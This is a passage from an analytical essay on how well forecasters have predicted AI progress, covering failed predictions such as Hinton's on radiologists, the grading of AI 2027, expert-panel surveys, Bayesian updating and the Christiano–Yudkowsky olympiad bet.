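Armstrong and Sotala concluded that forecasters were overconfident and recommended much greater uncertainty about every timeline. Their evidence does not support moving all dates later, let alone by a particular number of years.

### Radiologists and driverless cars

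A more recent failed forecast came from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, he said it was "completely obvious" that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, or ten at most, and that people should stop training radiologists.

*A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that ten years later the United States has about 10% more active radiologists and a shortage of them. Their average salary reached $571,000 in 2025. Besides reading scans, radiologists advise other doctors, monitor patients and sometimes perform procedures. Medicare and Medicaid, the large public insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. Cheaper and faster imaging, partly due to AI, has also increased the number of scans to read.

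The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. The number of radiologists is a good test of the advice, but not of the prediction, which was about how well AI would do their tasks. Hinton has since conceded that he spoke too broadly. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he says he meant only image analysis and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. A broad prediction like his is easier to redefine nine years later than a numerical forecast on Hypermind.

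Driverless cars also arrived later than predicted. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. The company began selling rides in June 2025, in one city, with a small fleet and an employee in each car. By then its rival Waymo was already carrying passengers in several cities with nobody at the wheel, so driverless taxis existed, but on a far smaller scale than Musk had promised.

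### The grading of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Its many numerical predictions make it unusually easy to check.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who had co-written AI 2027, published *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). They estimated that the quantities they could measure were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a year of the scenario takes about eighteen and a half months. In July, after more data had come in, they raised the estimate to about 75%, or sixteen months.

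The single figure combines results that varied widely. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than predicted, to about $20 billion a year rather than $18 billion. Results for coding were ambiguous. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes 80% of the time. This length was growing at 1.04 times the pace predicted by the model behind the scenario, but at 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, which contained an error.

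The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. In February, averaging over categories gave 58% to 66%, while averaging over individual predictions gave 75% and their median was 84%. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put the range at 70% to 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Some of that rise may come from a change in what they counted, because the update dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the slow one for SWE-bench Verified.

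A pace below 100% does not by itself make the authors' forecasts too fast. They chose 2027 because it was their most likely year, and their medians were somewhat later. In August 2026, Lifland's median for AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers was January 2030. His 10th percentile was June 2027, less than three years earlier, while his 90th was October 2070. When a distribution is this lopsided, the most likely date comes well before the median, so events will usually happen later than in a story built on that date.

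Then, in November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their own model had implied a less than 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. METR's estimate is uncertain, and anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate is plausible. Still, the group, which many readers considered reckless, had apparently underestimated how much AI would speed up progress, the quantity it cares about most.

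### Which misses people remember

A list of predictions can make forecasters look too bold or too timid, depending on which predictions it includes. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the website AI Forecast Ledger, collects what it calls "the loudest public predictions about AI". By August, five had been resolved. Four of them had failed, all because progress was slower than predicted, including Hinton's and a prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Collections of loud predictions tend to show this pattern because few people make headlines by predicting that not much will happen. The annual review *2025 in AI predictions* also found that most of the predictions it checked had overestimated AI, and it warns of the same selection effect.

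Accounts of MATH select in the opposite direction, because people tell the story when the error is large. Forecasts that turned out about right attract less attention. Alexander judged that, as of 2023, the researchers Katja Grace surveyed in 2016 were "just right" overall on 32 milestones. Forecasters in the 2025 AI Digest survey were also mostly close. The Metaculus and persuasion tournaments are better evidence than any collection of famous misses because their organisers fixed the questions before anyone knew the answers.

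Optimistic and pessimistic errors also tend to concern different kinds of question. Most of the large pessimistic errors are about tasks with checkable answers, especially in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the one about the equations of fluid flow. Todd (2026) cites this in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, a check of eighteen months of forecasts. He found that nearly everyone had expected slower progress than occurred, except the leaders of AI companies, whose six-month predictions took between six and eighteen months to come true. Todd had previously argued that general AI might arrive by 2030, and he chose which forecasts to check, so the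 same worry about selection applies to his list.

The optimistic errors are more often about what people and institutions will do with a technology, as with radiologists and robotaxis. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds the same division in Kokotajlo's work. His 2021 forecast of the years to 2026 correctly predicted chatbots, models that write notes to themselves as they reason, and the approximate size of the largest training run in 2024. He also expected a surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into ideological camps, and neither happened as he described. *AI 2027* had China merging its AI projects by mid-2026, but its laboratories still compete.

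The division has exceptions on both sides. Simon's chess prediction and the SWE-bench figure in *AI 2027* were about ability, and both were too fast. Revenue depends on customers, yet it grew faster than superforecasters expected. They forecast that OpenAI and Anthropic would reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. Most forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd judges that they were right. Someone who had moved all her forecasts earlier after the MATH result would have been more accurate about revenue and less accurate about jobs.

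## Whether forecasters corrected themselves after the early misses

Anyone who forecast a benchmark score after 2022 could have known how badly the Hypermind crowd had done on MATH. If forecasters had learned from that, some of their later forecasts should have been too high and others too low. But most of the mathematics and programming forecasts that could be checked since 2025 were again too low. People who revise their beliefs correctly can also be surprised several times in the same direction, so these errors suggest a failure to learn but don't prove it.

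### Conservation of expected evidence

Suppose a forecaster will learn tomorrow whether some event *E* happened, and it bears on a hypothesis *H*. Weighting each belief she might hold tomorrow by her chance of holding it gives

P(*E*) × P(*H* given *E*) + P(not *E*) × P(*H* given not *E*)
= P(*H* and *E*) + P(*H* and not *E*) = P(*H*).

A forecaster's present belief should equal the average of her possible future beliefs. If she thinks tomorrow's news will raise her probability on average, she should raise it now. This rule is called conservation of expected evidence, and mathematicians call a quantity that behaves this way a martingale. The rule holds exactly for probabilities and averages, but only roughly for medians, which most forecasters publish.

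The rule allows someone to predict which way she will probably change her mind, though people often think it doesn't. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains why it does in a 2023 essay on predictable updating about AI risk. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election, and is about to open a newspaper that will settle it, should expect to become more confident. She has a 99% chance of gaining one percentage point and a 1% chance of losing 99, so her average change is zero.

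The rule also limits how likely a large change can be. If she gives something a probability of *p*, the chance that her estimate will later reach *x* times *p* is at most 1/*x*. Otherwise those cases alone would raise the average of her future beliefs above *p*. Someone who puts a risk at 1% should expect at most a one-in-ten chance of ever raising it to 10%.

Carlsmith wrote the essay because he had noticed people, himself included, becoming more worried about AI whenever a better model appeared, even when they had expected better models. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that a future model will be "scary smart", and would put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. She should then put the risk today at 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. If she says 10% because the model still feels abstract to her, she will probably become much more worried later, for reasons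 she could have taken into account already.

He had made a similar mistake. In an earlier report he put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance of sufficiently advanced AI by then at 65%, which implies a risk of about 8% (0.05 / 0.65) if such AI arrives. When he imagined facing machines that outdid people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant, so he concluded that 5% was too low.

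A predictable rise in worry isn't always a mistake. In an example that Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace, someone in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is none, she will pass a sign saying so after one mile. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill her, so her risk of dying is 8%. She should expect to see no sign, which will raise the risk to 10%. But the missing sign can't justify raising it to 50%.

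### How a careful forecaster can keep being surprised

Suppose a forecaster thinks an index of AI capability is growing by either 8 or 15 points a year and considers the two rates equally likely. Actual gains vary around the true rate with a standard deviation of 5 points. She forecasts the average of the two rates, weighted by her belief in each. If the index then gains 15 points three years running, Bayes' rule gives these results:

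| Year | Forecast gain | Actual gain | Miss | Belief in the faster rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.5 | 15 | 3.5 | 73% |
| 2 | 13.1 | 15 | 1.9 | 88% |
| 3 | 14.1 | 15 | 0.9 | 95% |

All three of her forecasts were too low, but she did nothing wrong, because at the start she was just as likely to make a run of forecasts that were too high. Her misses shrink because she is learning, whereas a forecaster who stuck to the slower rate would miss by 7 points every year.

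The dates of the forecasts matter too. If someone makes ten forecasts in one month and AI progress speeds up the next, all ten may be too low because of a single surprise. If she raises her forecasts after a surprise and then has to raise them again, that is better evidence of poor learning. Under the martingale rule, one upward revision should not make another more likely.

### The expert panel

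LEAP is well suited to testing whether forecasters correct themselves because it surveys many of the same people every month. The panel includes 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and a sample of the general public, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). On most numerical questions, participants give a median and the 25th and 75th percentiles, and they explain their reasoning in writing. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

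Four of the panel's questions already have informative results:

| Question | Asked in | Median expert's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 2025 | 75% by 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize problem | 2025 | 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | OpenAI published a solution in September 2026 |
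| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score | November–December 2025 | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% just after the survey closed |
| Task length at 80% success | April–May 2026 | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May 2026 |

The clearest miss is on FrontierMath, a set of problems that might take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. AI passed the experts' median forecast for 2030 more than four years early. The experts still did better than the public, whose median forecast was 50%, and 23% of the experts had expected a score of at least 90% by 2030.

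The LiveCodeBench result is weaker evidence, though it looks just as bad. The benchmark tests difficult programming, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already matched the experts' median for the end of 2030. But a reader pointed out that the hard set had only 15 problems. When the survey opened, the best models had solved one each and three between them. GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts' median for 2026 was 14%, or about two problems, so it was off by three. OpenAI had also released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, nine days before the survey closed, so a few late respondents could have tried it.

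The timing of this check also makes the panel look worse. A record score can show at any time that a forecast for 2030 was too low, but nobody can show that one was too high until 2030 is over. Even if the panel's errors were evenly balanced, a review in 2026 would mostly find forecasts that were too low. Old predictions of human-level AI have the opposite problem, because a review can find predicted dates that were too early but can't show that any were too late until such AI exists.

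The question about task length is a better test of whether the panel learned from these surprises, because the panel answered it after many of them had happened. It uses METR's time horizon, the length of software task that an AI system completes 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, a little over eight months later. That is about 1.2 doublings (log₂(3.4 / 1.5)), or one about every seven months.

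That is slightly slower than the average from 2019 to 2025, when METR's time horizons at 50% success doubled a little less than twice a year. In 2025, according to Redwood Research, they doubled about every three and a half months. At that pace, 1.5 hours would grow to nearly 8 by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. The experts' median could still prove right only if progress nearly stopped for the rest of the year.

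In the same survey, the LEAP panel predicted when the 80% time horizon would reach eight hours. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in 2030 would take only 1.2 doublings in at least three years. So the typical expert either expected progress to slow sharply after 2026 or doubted that METR could still measure such long tasks. Superforecasters had been further off than experts on AI in the 2022 tournament, but here they expected faster progress.

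The panel also answered one broad question twice, nine months apart, about how important AI will be by 2040. Answers were on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Each answer is a probability-weighted average, so the martingale rule applies to it exactly.

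These revisions are too small to count against the panel. About 15% of participants raised their answer by more than one level, and 11% lowered theirs by as much. The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, which halved the gap between the groups. If that keeps happening, superforecasters could save time by giving the experts' view more weight from the start.

### Dates for a Millennium Prize problem

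The Millennium Prize problems are seven math problems, each with a million-dollar reward from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The panel's forecasts are hard to score because the question depended on the institute's rules. Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that a solution counts only after it has appeared in a qualifying publication, at least two years have passed and mathematicians have generally accepted it. This process took seven years for the one problem solved previously.

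Because of the two-year wait, OpenAI's solution of September 2026 can't count before September 2028. The answer for 2027 will almost certainly be no, so the experts' 10% forecast was too high for the question as written, even though AI solved a problem within about a year of the survey. Their 20% forecast for 2030 is a better guide to what they thought AI could do, though some may have lowered it because of the wait.

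Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in that interview, had read the rules and gave only 2% for 2027, but he gave 40% for 2030, about twice the panel's median. His main reason was a remark from early 2025 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Mayland had to judge whether this was hype, and he gave it more weight than the fact that the problems had been open for about a century on average and only one had been solved. A rival company solved one first, only a few months after the date Hassabis had suggested.

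AI researchers had expected a much longer wait. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the survey behind the median date of about 2054 that Todd cites. The survey is the latest round of a series Grace started in 2016, and its respondents had all published at leading AI conferences. In December 2024, their median forecast put the event nearly thirty years away, and it happened within two.

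A straight line between the LEAP experts' probabilities for 2030 and 2040 passes 50% in the later 2030s, more than fifteen years earlier than the researchers' median from the previous winter. Opinion may have moved a long way in a few months, but the two groups contained different people, and the LEAP question also counted solutions that AI only helped to find. The LEAP experts' date was still about a decade too late.

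### Three forecasters who changed their minds

On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted the longest 50% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The record was then just under five hours. Extending the trend since 2019 gave a little under 20 hours, but growth seemed to have been faster recently, so she set her median higher, at 24 hours. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was 40.

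Cotra withdrew the forecast within two months, in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026). In February, METR had estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours. The estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. But of the 19 tasks that take people more than eight hours, the model had solved 14 at least some of the time. AI agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take people weeks or months. Cotra now guessed that the time horizon would exceed 100 hours by December, if anyone could still measure it.

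Her January forecast gave only about a 1% chance to a time horizon above 100 hours, if we fit a bell curve in the logarithm of hours to her median and 80th percentile. By March she thought it more likely than not. Under the 1/*x* rule, her chance of ever revising that far should have been no more than about 2%. She had published only three percentiles, so she may have had a longer tail in mind than the fitted curve has, but the forecast still looks too narrow at the top.

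Cotra's forecast may also have been centred too low. If time horizons had kept doubling every three and a half months, as in 2025, they would have reached about 47 hours by the end of 2026. That is above her 80th percentile, so she gave less than a one-in-five chance to the 2025 pace continuing. But recent benchmark forecasts gave her little reason to think she would be far too low, since the medians in the 2025 AI Digest survey had been close to that year's results.

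One forecaster at Redwood Research nearly doubled their probability that AI research would be automated by the end of 2028. They had expected progress to be slightly slower in 2026 than in 2025. Two models at the end of 2025 were better than expected, but this changed the forecaster's view little, since some models are bound to be good. When the next model also exceeded their updated expectations, they concluded that progress would be faster in 2026 than in 2025.

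Redwood Research also identified a specific mistake. The forecaster had expected AI's time horizon to be about four times longer on easily checked software tasks than on METR's tasks. It now seemed about twenty times longer, because an agent can write tests for its own work and fix errors until the tests pass. AI's judgement on less clear-cut questions was improving much more slowly, so a forecaster who raised every estimate equally would have overcorrected on work that depends on judgement.

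Todd also scored the forecasts he had made as a member of the LEAP panel. He counts three results inside his intervals and two far above them. He had predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it had already reached 40% by the end of 2025. On LiveCodeBench Pro he had predicted 23% by the end of 2026, and by his figures the record was 53% a year earlier. He had also given AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by December 2027, thinking there might be a wide gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas.

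Todd gives two main reasons why his forecasts were too slow. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or fade, so he often placed his forecasts halfway between the two trends. That was reasonable, and the forecaster in the invented example did the same in her first year. He also hadn't realized that when a benchmark score is low, going from 10% to 20% is about as big a step as going from 2% to 4%. In log-odds these steps are 0.81 and 0.71, while going from 10% to 12% is only 0.20. He says he had corrected both problems by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved.

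### Whether the pace itself rose

These forecasters may have kept returning to an old, slow trend, or AI may have sped up after they formed their views. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, helps distinguish these explanations. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fits two lines to the 17 models that set a new record on the index between December 2021 and December 2025, one straight and one that could bend once, and compares them.

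The best-fitting line bends in April 2024, when progress sped up from about 8 points a year to about 15, the same rates as in the invented example. The data favoured a bent line over a straight one by a Bayes factor of 5.7, which would raise the probability of a speed-up from 50% to 85%. The 90% interval for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times. METR's time horizons also grew about 40% faster from October 2024. Epoch AI's April 2026 comparison of four measures mostly supported a speed-up too.

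The two indices may not be independent evidence. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* suggests that a shared measurement quirk could explain why both sped up in 2024, since people choose benchmarks partly to suit the models available at the time. The cause of the speed-up is also unclear, which makes it harder to say how long the faster pace will last. Epoch AI links it to reasoning models, but *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* points out that the faster trend in time horizons seems to begin around February or March 2024, months before OpenAI released the first reasoning model in September. Several non-reasoning models also lie on the faster trend.

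A quirk of measurement would not excuse the forecasters, though, because they were predicting the measurements. Whatever made the scores rise faster, a good forecaster should have noticed and adjusted. Whether these forecasters did poorly therefore depends on when they could have noticed.

The speed-up that Epoch AI found came nearly two years after Minerva, so it can't explain the errors on MATH and MMLU in June 2022. It is a much better excuse for forecasts from early 2025. In January of that year, the old and new trends on the index would have been only about five points apart. Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges for individual leading models of the time are three to seven points wide, so a few strong results could have been noise. By August, when the LEAP panel was answering its first questions, the gap had grown to more than nine points. A careful forecaster could have leaned towards the faster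 trend by then, but the FrontierMath results would still have surprised her.

By April 2026 the speed-up was public knowledge. Epoch AI had published its second analysis four days before the LEAP survey on time horizons opened, and Cotra had withdrawn her forecast the month before. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had reported that even the group behind *AI 2027* had underestimated recent progress in coding. Yet the median expert predicted growth at roughly the pace of 2019 to 2025. One defence of that prediction is that METR was running out of long tasks, so measured time horizons might have stalled even if the models kept improving. But Todd forecast six hours for the same date, and in October he still thought his forecast was on track.

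The evidence for a speed-up comes mostly from mathematics and programming, where AI companies can train models more easily because a computer can check the answers. Progress showed no sign of speeding up on WeirdML, the fourth measure in Epoch AI's later analysis. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working machine-learning code and no outside tools, and companies have not concentrated on training for such conditions. There is only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a modest change. For now, the case for expecting faster progress than before 2024 is strong for work that a computer can check and much weaker for other work.

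## Whether accurate forecasters hold shorter timelines

People who treat a beaten forecast as evidence of short timelines often argue that those with short timelines expected the result. If they gave it twice the probability that people with long timelines did, the result favours short timelines by a likelihood ratio of about 2.

The ratio between two people's forecasts is only a rough substitute for the ratio between the probabilities that two views imply, because hardly anyone is certain of either view. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two forecasters agree a result has a 20% chance in a fast world and a 5% chance in a slow one. Ann is 80% sure the world is fast, and Bob is 20% sure. Ann's forecast is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 5% = 17%, and Bob's is 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 5% = 8%. Their forecasts differ by a factor of about 2, though the result is four times as likely in the fast world. If Ann's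 forecast were instead higher because she knows more mathematics, comparing it with Bob's would provide no evidence about timelines.

Testing whether people with short timelines forecast better requires forecasters who have put both their predictions and their timelines on record, and few have done so.

### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets high-school students six problems in two sessions of four and a half hours. In July 2025, models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six and scored 35 of 42 points, the minimum for a gold medal. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) quotes the olympiad's president confirming Google's score. OpenAI had three former medallists grade its model's proofs.

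In the 2022 persuasion tournament, the median forecast for when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035 among superforecasters and 2030 among domain experts. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters gave a 2.3% probability of this happening by July 2025, while experts gave 8.6%, which is 3.7 times as high. The experts' median date for "Advanced AI" was also 14 years earlier than the superforecasters'. In this case, the group that expected AI sooner gave the result a higher probability, as the argument requires.

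It's hard to attribute that to the timelines, though. The experts knew more about AI, and they were also more optimistic about hydrogen and carbon capture, where optimism was a mistake. A better test would compare people with the same background but different timelines. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, finds no empirical basis for deciding whether knowledge of AI or skill at forecasting matters more for predicting general AI.

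People who worked on AI mathematics could also forecast its progress poorly. In 2021, Alexander Wei, who later led OpenAI's olympiad effort, was Steinhardt's doctoral student, and Steinhardt had him forecast the record score on the MATH benchmark for July 2025. Wei predicted 30% and thought everyone else was too optimistic.

By the summer of 2025, an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) was much less surprising than it had once been. Google's system had scored 28 points the year before, although it took longer than the contest allows. In *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025), a discussion of the result, one participant recalls that a prediction market put the chance of gold at about 40% just before the announcement, down from around 85% earlier. Someone who had already shortened her timeline after the 2024 score shouldn't update in 2025 as if she still held a 2022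 forecast.

The exam may also have been unusually easy. One commenter in the same discussion calculated from past difficulty ratings that there was only an 8% chance of the third problem being as easy as it was in 2025, and that no olympiad in twenty years had contained five problems this manageable. Solving exactly five problems left no points to spare for gold, so an exam of normal difficulty might have resulted in silver.

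### The bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky

After a debate in November 2021, the AI alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky each gave a probability of an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). No money was at stake. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) sets out the terms. An AI had to win gold at one of the four olympiads from 2022 to 2025. It had to be built before that year's contest and work within the contest's time limits. Christiano put the probability at 8%. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%", which Christiano took as 16% because Yudkowsky never revised it.

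The two probabilities were for slightly different events. Yudkowsky's was for the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, which allowed about five months more than Christiano's. On a prediction market about the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano called this mismatch the largest point of confusion and said his 8% was for the stricter version. The mismatch made no difference in the end, as the market resolved to yes and Christiano confirmed the outcome.

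The likelihood ratio is 0.16 / 0.08 = 2, or one bit, in favour of Yudkowsky. Had no AI won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92 / 0.84 ≈ 1.1 in favour of Christiano, or about an eighth of a bit. Christiano at first wrote that if Yudkowsky won, someone who had trusted the two men equally should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. A commenter objected that neither had thought about the question for long, and Christiano agreed that not updating much would be reasonable.

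A ratio of 2 is also only a modest win for Yudkowsky, because he gave an 84% chance that the event would not happen. Another commenter guessed that most people working in deep learning would have given it more than a 16% chance. Christiano said this made him uneasy about the bet, and that he would have preferred Yudkowsky to hold the more unusual opinion.

Christiano did something more useful for the question of timelines, which was to write down beforehand how a gold medal would change his own. It would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%. That doubles the odds, from 1/3 to 2/3. Combined with his 8% for gold, it implies that he gave gold a 12.8% chance if transformative AI was coming by 2040 and 6.4% if it wasn't:

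0.25 × 12.8% + 0.75 × 6.4% = 8%.

Hindsight can't have affected these numbers. They are one person's estimates, and he called them rough, but the argument depends on this sort of evidence. He added that he would update somewhat less if an AI won gold without being able to solve the hardest problems. That happened, since both companies' models failed on the sixth problem, which is usually the hardest. Christiano had put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem in any of the four years at only 4%.

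The two men disagreed mainly about how smoothly AI will advance. Christiano expects a fairly continuous rise, with heavy investment and rapid economic growth before AI far surpasses people. Yudkowsky expects something more abrupt. He thought, for example, that the world economy was more likely on Christiano's view than on his own to double within some four-year period before the end came. Christiano said that a gold medal would raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", a sudden jump in AI's power, from 30% to 50%.

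How smoothly AI advances is a different question from when it arrives. Either a sudden jump or a smooth rise could reach the same point in 2030 or in 2090. After the bet was decided, one reader thought people had confused the two questions because Christiano seemed to believe in both slow timelines and a smooth takeoff. Yudkowsky's win is therefore only indirect evidence about dates. Christiano doubted that it was much evidence about smoothness either, because AI theorem-proving had hardly any trend to extrapolate and few people had invested in it.

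### The 2025 AI Digest survey

Around the turn of 2025, AI Digest, a website about AI progress, collected forecasts of how far AI would advance by the end of 2025. The 421 respondents, recruited mostly through its newsletter and posts on X, answered questions about five benchmarks, OpenAI's own ratings of how dangerous its models were, the revenue of three AI companies and public concern about AI. They also said when they expected "High-Level Machine Intelligence", defined as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their accuracy can therefore be compared directly with their timelines.

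| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

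The benchmark forecasts were good, and for at least one year, forecasters with a strong interest in AI avoided the mistake of 2021. Two medians were almost exact, one was too high and two were too low. The 80% credible intervals that some respondents gave were also about the right width. By Epoch AI's count, 70% to 87% of them contained the result, depending on the benchmark, and the average across the five was 81%.

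Forecasters who expected High-Level Machine Intelligence by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but they were no more accurate. Their accuracy scores on the benchmark questions averaged −0.014, compared with +0.059 for the others, where higher is better and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. If the two groups were equally accurate, a gap at least that wide would appear by chance 39% of the time.

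This is what we should expect when some results come in above the median forecast and others below it. Forecasters who predicted high scores were more accurate on Cybench but less accurate on SWE-bench Verified. Anyone who looked only at Cybench would have concluded that the year's results favoured short timelines.

The comparison is seriously limited because hardly anyone in the sample had long timelines. Half the respondents expected High-Level Machine Intelligence by 2030 and 90% expected it by 2040. About three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. Most of the "later" group expected it in the 2030s, and many of them have short timelines by any ordinary standard. The survey therefore compared short timelines with very short ones, and it can't show how people who don't expect it until 2070 would have done.

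The date on which people answered also complicates the comparison between timelines and accuracy. In December 2024, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to about 24% and the SWE-bench Verified record to about 72%. On FrontierMath, the median forecast made before the announcement was about 30% below the final result, and the median forecast made after it was about 10% above. The overall median of 40% looks accurate partly because these errors cancelled. Whether people answered before or after the announcement may have affected their FrontierMath forecasts more than their timelines did.

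Respondents' biggest error was on revenue. The companies earned nearly twice the median forecast, and only 58% of the 80% intervals contained the result. The error is not fully explained by the outdated starting figure, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The better figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion, and even tripling it, at the high end of the growth many respondents assumed, gives only $19.2 billion. These respondents were about as bullish as any group in the world, yet they underestimated what customers would pay. This counts against the claim that people with short timelines are carried away by test scores and overrate AI's usefulness. Respondents did overestimate public alarm, with a median forecast that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, when only about 0.6% did.

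Cotra, who came third, showed the same pattern of errors. She reports in Planned Obsolescence that she was too optimistic about every benchmark except FrontierMath, which she had forecast a week before o3, and that she predicted revenue of about $17 billion. Her timeline was in the middle of the range. In *AI Timelines*, an earlier written dialogue, she gave a median of 13 years until AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs, while Kokotajlo gave 4 and Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, gave 40. One person's rank could easily be luck, so this doesn't show that people with middling timelines forecast best.

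Todd's ranking of groups fits the argument best, with the leaders of AI companies the most accurate and superforecasters the least. But the leaders can see their own unreleased models, which would improve their forecasts for the next year even if it didn't help them forecast 2040.

### Accuracy and views about risk

The organisers of the persuasion tournament tested whether good short-run forecasters hold different views about the long run. They divided participants into four groups by accuracy on the 38 questions with known answers, then compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100, including risks from AI. The correlations between accuracy and long-run risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

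These are estimates of risk, not timelines, since a person can expect transformative AI by 2035 and think it will be safe. The two are still related, because transformative AI that doesn't arrive until 2150 can't cause a catastrophe by 2100.

A correlation near zero could mean that accurate forecasters have no distinctive view of the risks. It could also mean that the scores were too noisy to show who the accurate forecasters were. A standard formula connects these possibilities:

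observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability,

where reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting skill and not from luck. (It assumes that the risk estimates themselves contain no noise.) Suppose that the true correlation between skill and concern about AI is 0.3, and that only 20% of the variation in scores reflects skill. The expected correlation in the data is then 0.3 × √0.2 ≈ 0.13. With 169 participants, a correlation has to reach about 2/√169 ≈ 0.15 before statisticians would call it significant. A real relationship of moderate size would probably have gone undetected. A very strong one would have been harder to miss, because a true correlation of 0.8 would have shown up as about 0.36.

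The 20% is invented, but there are reasons to think the true figure is low. The tournament's most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, while members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. This suggests the questions could distinguish serious forecasters from ordinary people but could do little to rank serious forecasters against each other.

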